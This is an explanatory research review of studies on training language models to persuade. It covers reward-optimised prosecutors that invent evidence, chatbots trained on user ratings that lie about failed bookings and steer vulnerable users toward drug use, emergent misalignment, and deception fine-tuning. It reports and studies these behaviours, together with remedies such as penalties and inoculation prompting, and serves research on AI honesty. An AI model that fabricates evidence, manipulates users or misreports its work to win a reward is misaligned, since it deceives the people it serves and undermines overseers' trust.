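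Across the political experiments in the first two studies, the AI moved people by 13.9 points on average, compared with 10.6 for the same kind of prompt in 2025. The later experiments used only ten issues, which the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue, so newer models may not explain the whole difference. But if they explain even half of it, upgrading the model increased persuasion more than supervised fine-tuning had.

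These experiments don't show how much fine-tuning would add to models this strong. Training them to imitate champion debaters would probably not help, since it might teach them to write shorter replies with fewer claims. Records of which AI conversations changed people's minds could be more useful, especially for training a reward model. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not let the researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

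## What happens when a model is rewarded for changing minds?

Because reinforcement learning needs only a score, it can lead a model to methods that nobody demonstrated or asked for. If the score measures only how far the listener's belief moved, an invented fact can score as high as a true one. In experiments with simulated listeners, models trained this way became much more persuasive and fabricated far more evidence, even though their prompts told them to be honest.

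### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

In most persuasion experiments, the model can introduce any fact, which makes fabrication hard to identify. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using records of trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. In each game, a model playing the prosecutor receives a list of the evidence and has three turns to convince another model, playing a juror, that the defendant is guilty. A claim counts as fabricated if it asserts a specific fact, such as a witness, document or date, that appears nowhere in the case material.

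The juror model reports its probability of guilt after each turn, and the prosecutor's reward is:

reward = μ3 − μ0 + 0.1·f

Here μ0 is the juror's starting belief, μ3 is its belief after the third turn, and f is a score for formatting the answer correctly. The reward does not depend on whether the argument is true. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on 100 others. A neutral juror started at a belief of 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

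Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. Both trained models brought the juror to about 96% certainty. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the 4B model fabricated something in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one, although it was prompted to be honest about what it presented.

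In one theft trial, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and footage from a pub's surveillance camera. A human juror would presumably have noticed that the footage was invented, because the trial records end in 1913, before surveillance cameras existed.

A separate model audited each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which the researchers class as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort information, for example through false promises or rumours, and seven are coercive, such as threats or impersonating an authority. The average number of misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Fabrications increased much more, partly because the audit counts each strategy only once per game. The largest increases among the misaligned strategies were in false information, misrepresentation and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

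The audit counts manipulation only approximately. Its 31 acceptable strategies include time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear, which Akbulut and colleagues would often count as manipulative cues. It also counts it as coercion when a prosecutor says the evidence puts the probability of guilt above 90%, though many people would consider this merely overconfident. The number of fabrications is better evidence of manipulation, because inventing evidence is also manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

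### Why fabrication paid off

To find out which strategies went with a high reward, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games in which the two models faced the stubborn juror under various prompts. Some trials are easier to win than others, and some prompts make a model more persuasive whatever strategy it uses. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effect of each trial and of each combination of model and prompt from the juror's final belief, then correlated each strategy with the remainder.

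Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, but logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) also did well. Honest arguments could also earn a high reward, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. These are only correlations. Longer arguments may contain more of every strategy, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the number of claims was closely linked to persuasion.

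The models fabricated about one claim per game before training, so reinforcement learning had plenty to amplify, and the juror's instructions made fabrication especially effective. They said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal was always true. The juror therefore had no reason to doubt an invented witness, and there was no defence lawyer to object. Real people can be sceptical or look things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on real people's changes of mind and used it to select replies, the Llama models became only slightly less accurate, but selecting replies is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

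The fabrication carried over to other persuasion games. Wei and colleagues tested the trained models, without further training, as a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a tired patient. Both models made substantially more fabricated claims than before training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. Since these are still persuasion games, the result is not evidence of emergent misalignment.

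### A listener that resists pressure

A different simulated listener might reward better behaviour. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) instructed their simulated listeners to become more resistant when the persuader was pushy or repetitive. Each listener also had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being told what to do.

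They rewarded the persuader for progress at every turn as well as for the final decision. After each reply, they asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions in a discarded copy of the conversation: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was now more open to the proposal. The belief score B is the average, across the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The reward for turn t is:

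(B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

These rewards add up to half the total change in B over a conversation. The model is therefore still rewarded for changing the listener's mind, but the individual rewards show which turns helped.

The trained model, a Qwen3-4B, won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best prompted model won it in 25.8%, in a comparison that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore beat a prompt by a wide margin, unlike the supervised fine-tuning that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But only the Qwen model had been trained against the listener model used in the test. Liu and colleagues report that the learned skill also transferred to unfamiliar listener models, but they don't report whether it works on people.

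The acceptance rate measures persuasion, not manipulation. The listener's dislike of pressure should discourage some coercive tactics, but none of the three questions is about whether the persuader's claims are true.

### Lying or losing track of the evidence

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model fabricates evidence that it can recognise isn't in the record, and hallucination when it fabricates evidence because it fails to recognise this. They collected fabricated claims from each model before, halfway through and at the end of training, then asked the model at each of these stages whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, they showed the model the evidence and asked. In the other, they replayed the trial up to the fabrication and had the judge demand a truthful answer.

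Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But models with more training were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications, and they made more mistakes when questioned in their role as prosecutor. The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination.

However, a wrong answer in the courtroom version of the test is ambiguous. A model trained to win has a reason to vouch for its own evidence in front of the judge, so the answer could be another lie. The direct question has less of this problem, but training may still have made the model more willing to accept anything that points towards guilt.

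Another experiment suggests that hallucination was not the main cause. Wei and colleagues added training in recognising fabrications, and the models became almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Being able to recognise a fabrication when asked evidently didn't stop them from writing one. However, the strategy count wouldn't show a fall from six fabrications in a game to three.

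### Competing for customers, voters and likes

The courtroom models invented evidence in almost every game. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a much smaller effect in more commercial settings. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote competing versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 people with different life stories. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version most of this simulated audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

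The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other columns show the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training.

| Task and model | Win rate | Misleading or unsupported claims | Other problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9 → 1.3 | – |
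| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3 → 2.6 | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7 → 7.2 | Populism: 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1 → 6.4 | Populism: 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7 → 4.8 | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8 → 5.5 | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0 → 1.4 |

The paper's abstract correctly reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but this is an increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains from one training run with harms from another, whereas each row of the table comes from a single run.

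Some of these problems are not manipulation. The populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might use. The disinformation check flags any number missing from the source, as when a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, sex and income, populism and misleading sales claims still increased on average. Election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

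All three prompts told the model to stay faithful to its source, but most of the problems still increased. The experiment had no version without that instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. A similar instruction worked on GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments, but nobody was training that model towards a conflicting goal.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Dishonesty can explain very little of this preference, because training increased the share of misleading pitches by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if all of those extra pitches had won instead of half, the win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points. The misleading claims seem to have been a by-product of the training.

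### Learning from users' ratings

User ratings of a chatbot's replies are an obvious source of rewards for companies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

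The chatbot could also learn to target vulnerable users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and treated everyone else normally. The researchers designed these users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from such people but doesn't measure how common such people are.

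Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Meta has since tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a Llama model. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Its tone became more bubbly, and too much weight on hearts could produce repetitive farewells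 such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Seeking heart reactions is far milder than encouraging drug use, but Han and colleagues did not measure manipulation, so their results don't show that real users are safe from what Williams and colleagues found in simulation. Their reward model also tended to give appropriate refusals lower scores, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. A later paper, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), proposes predicting several user behaviours instead of a single reaction, which makes it easier to see how a model is gaming its reward and to train against it.

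### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which strategies not to use. Wei and colleagues wrote a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, the prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 614 clean demonstrations, games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. With demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%. But the misaligned strategies quickly returned once the models were trained on the juror's belief alone, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better. Sometimes a model correctly listed the banned strategies in its written reasoning just before using them in its argument.

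The next version of the reward subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps, all with the guidance in the prompt.

| Training | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

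Combining the demonstrations with the penalty did best on both counts, with a balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The demonstrations and the penalty probably make up for each other's weaknesses. Demonstrations give the model effective honest arguments to build on, but a model rewarded for belief alone soon abandons them. The penalty removes the incentive to do so, but a model with few good honest arguments then has little to replace its old tactics. Demonstrations from the model's own clean games added almost nothing to the penalty's effect, which makes sense if they contained only arguments the model could already make.

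Making the models more honest still made them less persuasive. Training without the guidance or penalty had increased the belief shift by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model.

The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion. This may be partly because the penalty is the same for one fabricated claim as for six, so a model that has already fabricated one loses nothing more by adding others. A penalty for each fabricated claim might work better.

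The same model also played the juror, imposed the penalty and audited the final results. Training against an auditor can teach a model to write fabrications that the auditor misses. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts in a sample of 30 games, but the sample didn't include games played by models from the end of the penalty training.

Another option is to penalise false beliefs instead of particular strategies. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the house and nutrition games that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. It measured how far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth during a conversation, divided by the number of turns. This measure would detect a seller misleading a buyer with only true statements.

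In the house game, a Llama model trained to minimise this measure scored 0.11 on it, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its score for persuading the buyer was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Fine-tuning on filtered demonstrations alone reduced the measure to 0.25 and left the persuasion score almost unchanged at 0.52. Demonstrations may have worked well here because no later training rewarded the model for abandoning them.

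Abdulhai and colleagues could calculate the penalty because they knew the truth about every feature of the house. An operator would struggle to calculate one for a political argument or a stock tip. An operator who profits from persuasion also has little reason to use a penalty that makes the model less persuasive. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) therefore suggests that online marketplaces use reputation penalties to deter dishonesty by the AI agents that trade on them.

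## Does narrow manipulative training spread into broader misbehaviour?

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover. How far the change spreads seems to depend on what kind of assistant would have written the examples. After training on replies from a malicious character, a small model argued for plainly harmful acts in 82% of test conversations, although nobody had told it to persuade. The figure was only 4% after training on honest arguments about harmless subjects, but that training also made the model much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories.

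### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user about the flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Other researchers have since found the same effect with bad medical and financial advice, and Afonin and colleagues produced it with examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning.

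In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as teaching a security class. The model learned from the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

The control works less well on a newer model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated it with seven copies of GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The copies behaved well on ordinary questions, but when the researchers worded the questions like the training requests, with a mention of teaching and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The benign purpose had hidden some of GPT-4.1's misalignment instead of preventing it.

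Training a model on some other kind of bad behaviour might make it manipulative, and training it on persuasion or manipulation might make it misbehave in other ways. Wei and colleagues saw fabrication spread only to other persuasion games, so their result leaves the second possibility open.

### Persuading without being told to

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) looked for spread in both directions using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran the APE test without the system prompt's instruction to persuade and measured how often the model's first reply still argued for the claim the simulated user had rejected. Like the original test, this version measures attempts to persuade, not manipulative tactics.

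The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on harmful replies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written in the role of an evil character. They fine-tuned another on about 1,000 persuasive arguments from a published Anthropic dataset on uncontroversial topics. They first removed 280 arguments that relied on deception, so this copy learned only from truthful persuasion. The table shows how often each version argued for three kinds of claim.

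| Claims | Original model | Malicious character | Honest persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The malicious copy's attempts to defend harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. The simulated user rejects these facts too, so a model that had only learned to contradict people would still have defended them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the copy was trying to persuade users of falsehoods. However, the judge counts only arguments for the claim, so a reply that politely agreed with the mistaken user would score the same as one that argued for the falsehood.

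The copy trained on honest persuasion may well have become argumentative. It tried to persuade more often in five of the six categories, including harmless opinions (from 59% to 72%), and about as often as before on controversial claims. The original model tended to give balanced replies, but this copy often took a firm side. The spread to conspiracy theories could therefore reflect a general habit of taking sides, which the test counts as a problem when the side is a bad one. The one-sided scoring also misses any increase in arguments against conspiracy theories.

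The increase from 0% to 4% is weak evidence because it amounts to four of the 100 plainly harmful claims, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12 on a standard test). In one of the four replies, the model did write that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary, which is alarming given that it was fine-tuned only on truthful arguments about harmless subjects. But Chang and colleagues trained each copy only once and tested only one small model and one persuasion dataset.

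They also did not report how often the original model attempts persuasion when a prompt tells it to. The malicious copy's rate of attempted persuasion was 82% without any instruction, higher than the 59% that Kowal and colleagues found when they told GPT-4o to persuade, but GPT-4o is a different model. A prompt telling Qwen to play an evil character might have been just as effective, since a similar prompt produced more evil replies than fine-tuning on insecure code in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

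Activation steering had little effect on how often the model tried to persuade. Steering it towards evil, sycophancy or hallucination produced each trait but did not consistently increase persuasion attempts. Even a steering direction built from examples of persuasion in APE made little difference. Under single-layer steering, the most notable increase in attempts was on conspiracy theories, from 24% to 28%. No steered model argued for any plainly harmful claim.

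### Training on personality questionnaires

Psychologists use the term "Dark Triad" for three related personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to give models these traits by training them on psychologists' questionnaires. Each training example presented one statement, and the model learned to strongly agree or strongly disagree, whichever gave the higher score for the trait. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers were agreements, so a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

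The Machiavellian set contained only 36 statements. Lulla and colleagues trained seven base models on it, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama, and trained further copies on the other traits and on all three sets combined. They then gave the models moral dilemmas and a lying game. In some dilemmas, causing harm would break a moral rule and lead to a worse outcome, while in others it would break the rule but lead to a better outcome. In the lying game, sending another player a false message increased the model's payoff and reduced the other player's. The table shows averages across the base models.

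| Training | Accepts harm that is wrong by any standard | Accepts harm for a better outcome | Lies told, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

Training on all three sets, about 140 statements, raised the models' acceptance of harm that is wrong by any standard from 22.3% to 44.3%. Training on only the 36 Machiavellian statements raised it to 54.0%, although the results varied widely between models and runs. Lying increased less sharply, from about a third of opportunities to about half.

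These are large effects from very little data, but a questionnaire about lying and cheating is similar to a game about lying. Several of the Machiavellian statements approve of dishonesty outright. The training set-up also included a system prompt that told the model to simulate a personality profile and behave in line with its traits. If the untrained models took the tests without that prompt, the instruction to play a role explains part of the difference, and the study measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and prompting.

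### Do questionnaires show manipulation?

After the Machiavellian training, the models scored 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism on a different questionnaire, up from 2.73. The two questionnaires share no statements, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. But as with the personas that Bigelow and colleagues tested, agreeing with a manipulative statement is not the same as manipulating someone, so the scores don't show how the models would treat a user.

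Research on ordinary models gives good reason to doubt that self-reports predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with their choices in scenarios closely based on the statements used in those self-reports. The self-reports predicted the choices poorly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, as its title indicates.

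Questionnaires designed for people may not capture how language models differ, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new statements about typical model behaviour, such as flattering agreement and needless refusals. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with a judge model's ratings of their behaviour but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. A study that checks one model's self-reports against another model's ratings could therefore overstate how accurate the self-reports are.

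*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports can predict behaviour under some conditions, and attributes part of the gap between the two to broad personality categories, which predict specific actions poorly. Lulla and colleagues also asked the models for decisions, in the dilemmas and the lying game, but the models gave them as single numbers, about imaginary situations.

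Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that their models became generally less useful and worse at following instructions, because the models had adapted too closely to the short answers in the training data. A model that can do little beyond rating statements would make a poor manipulator, even if it scored high on Machiavellianism. The increase in lies is the result most relevant to manipulation, but it is also one of the smaller effects in the study.

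### Training a model to mislead

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, trained models directly on misleading answers. Each training set contained 1,500 trivia questions on five subjects, such as geography and music, with wrong answers for one subject and right answers for the other four. The researchers classed a wrong answer as deceptive if the original model could answer the question correctly.

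The models rarely deceived outside the target subject. GPT-4o misled on 64.72% of questions about that subject and 2.98% of the others. The rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 58.15% and 4.94%. The correct answers in the training data probably contained the deception by teaching the models when to be honest.

Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning. When Vaugrante and colleagues used the system prompt to tell models to deceive, GPT-4o did so in 53% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in about 80%. These tests included translation and arithmetic as well as trivia, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for fine-tuning. Gemini kept up the deception on fewer than 10% of follow-up questions. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuned models are more persistent.

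To look for broader misbehaviour, they trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading trivia answers, this time from a mixture of subjects, then gave the models 150 provocative prompts on topics such as religion and gender. Google's Perspective tool, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, scored the responses from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. Some responses contained crude prejudice, which was absent from the trivia training data.

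These averages use the most toxic of ten replies to each prompt, so a typical reply would score lower. Toxicity also differs from manipulation, since insulting people rarely wins them over. The researchers measured toxicity only in models trained entirely on deceptive data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models trained on mostly accurate data would also have become more toxic.

Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that such models might misbehave only in certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest of which were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Including safe examples in the training data can confine misbehaviour to one subject, but within that subject the model can still misbehave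 in ways it wasn't trained to.

### A persuader that gives its money away

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, found that learning to persuade made a model a softer bargainer. One would expect the opposite if the training had made it generally manipulative or selfish. In their game, one model asks for money for a cause, and another holds an imaginary $100 with instructions to keep as much as possible. The asking model may appeal to emotion or urgency but may not threaten or deceive.

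After fine-tuning on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, Qwen3-8B played in a tournament with 14 other models, including its original version. When it held the money, the fine-tuned model gave away 83.5% of it, compared with 12.4% for the original. Its chance of giving money in its first reply rose from 14% to 71%, and its average first gift rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

Sadab and colleagues attribute this to missing examples of refusal. In every training dialogue, the assistant did the persuading, so it almost never had to turn down a request. Another experiment supports the idea that such examples matter. They trained a smaller Qwen model on 842 replies by holders who had given nothing away, and its losses fell from 94.8% to 1.0%.

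The persuasion result has some weaknesses. The researchers had no comparison dataset that included refusals, so the explanation remains untested for that model. They also ran the original model through an online service and the fine-tuned one as a compressed local copy, which could account for some of the 71-percentage-point gap, but hardly all of it. A second model trained on the same dialogues gave away 43.0%, but the researchers didn't test its original version.

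The dialogues contained nothing malicious, so this result doesn't contradict the research on emergent misalignment. It does show that side effects needn't involve malicious behaviour. A company that trains a model to sell may end up with one that is too generous with refunds. Testing the model with harmful requests wouldn't reveal the problem, because asking for a refund isn't harmful.

### Deception across eight models

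Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single misalignment rate, which is a poor measure of manipulation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and left out test questions from the same field as the training data, so bad medical advice from a model trained to give it didn't count as spread. The two behaviours closest to manipulation were deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

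For each behaviour, they calculated:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model misbehaves every time after fine-tuning. The shift can be used to compare behaviours that start at different rates, but it can make an increase look larger than it is. Gemma 4 31B had a deception shift of 0.425. The models' deception rates before training were between 46% and 70%, so if Gemma started at 60%, it would have ended at 77%.

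Deception increased in every model and showed the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Sycophancy was much less consistent, with shifts from almost nothing to 0.438. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have been responsible. However, some of the increase may reflect lost ability. The model with the largest overall shift, Ministral 3 14B, also lost almost seven percentage points on general ability tests.

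Deception rose by only 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B, and the other behaviours barely changed. Some newer models may resist the effect, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less influence on this model because, given its unusual design, their LoRA adapters changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Model size did not predict how susceptible a model would be.

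The misalignment rate on the eight questions most studies use did not capture some of these changes. Averaged across the eight models, training on wrong answers to mathematics problems produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a deception shift of 0.31. Finding out whether a model has become deceptive therefore requires measuring deception directly.

### Why does narrow training spread?

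Domingues and colleagues identify three kinds of explanation: a hidden character in the model, the intentions that the data imply, and the training process itself. They point out that researchers have supported each with different models, data and training methods, which makes it hard to test the explanations against each other.

According to the first explanation, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes one of them more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, the researchers found a small set of patterns in the model's internal signals shared by four unrelated domains of bad advice. Removing those patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them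 to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from four open models. Training on bad examples strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering individual features could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models or return misaligned models almost to normal. If different kinds of bad data strengthen the same manipulation-related features, that could explain why a model trained on an evil character also starts trying to persuade people.

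Chang and colleagues' steering results fit this explanation poorly, because their steered model took on an evil character but did not argue for more harmful claims. The steering may have been too weak. They report only one strength for each method, and misalignment grew with steering strength in the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on the evil character may also have taught the model something else, such as how to respond to a user who objects.

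The character explanation also leaves open which data will bring out the malicious character. The second explanation, about implied intentions, addresses this. It can be expressed with the ratio R from the Bayesian account of examples in a prompt:

R = P(answer | request, malicious assistant) / P(answer | request, helpful assistant)

A helpful assistant would rarely slip security flaws into someone's program, so R is large and each example is evidence of malice. A helpful assistant would write flawed code if a teacher asked for it, so in that case R is close to 1 and the examples provide almost no evidence about the assistant's character. Truthful arguments on harmless subjects should also have an R close to 1, which fits the small effect of honest persuasion on plainly harmful claims. The comparison with Bayes' rule gives roughly the right predictions, although fine-tuning doesn't literally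 apply the rule.

Some results are hard to explain in this way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model somehow perceives malice in these answers, but such tastes have no obvious connection to malice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more.

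The chemistry result fits better with the third explanation, which focuses on the training process. Further training of any kind can overwrite some of a model's safety training. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite also found that models learn to be bad in general more easily than they learn to be bad in only one field. In their own experiments, misalignment usually increased as the model got better at reproducing the training answers. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none clearly reduced misalignment without making the model worse at the narrow task.

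The form of the data also matters. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. A model may learn more about how an assistant behaves from example replies than from a document with the same content. Early training that makes models better behaved doesn't seem to protect them much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained this way still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

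These explanations probably overlap. Training could change a hidden character, while the intentions implied by a dataset determine how strongly it promotes that character and the training process determines whether the change stays narrow. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The evidence for a hidden character is the strongest, because researchers could create or prevent misalignment by changing the model's internal signals. However, the most complete experiment of this kind used a single model.

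Researchers should be able to test these explanations against each other by training two copies of a model on the same bad answers, with a benign purpose stated for only one copy. Training would stop when both copies reproduce the answers equally well. Both should become equally misaligned if the training process alone is responsible, but the copy given a benign purpose should behave better if the implied intentions matter. The original experiment with insecure code comes close to this test, but stating a purpose also makes the flawed code easier to predict, so the copy given one may have had less to learn.

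### Inoculation prompting

The same reasoning suggests a way to limit the spread, called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example came with a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but often still in capitals.

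Because the prompt already explains the Spanish, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with a one-line prompt that described the assistant as malicious. This greatly reduced broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code, unusual tastes, and reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The prompt has to describe the problem to work. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws did not reduce broad misbehaviour.

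Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it works as an inoculation. This gives a simple way to choose the instruction. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

The unwanted behaviour doesn't disappear, however. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested them under a range of system prompts. With no system prompt, 1.2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 48.1% when the researchers brought back the inoculation prompt. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because the prompt openly asks for malicious behaviour.

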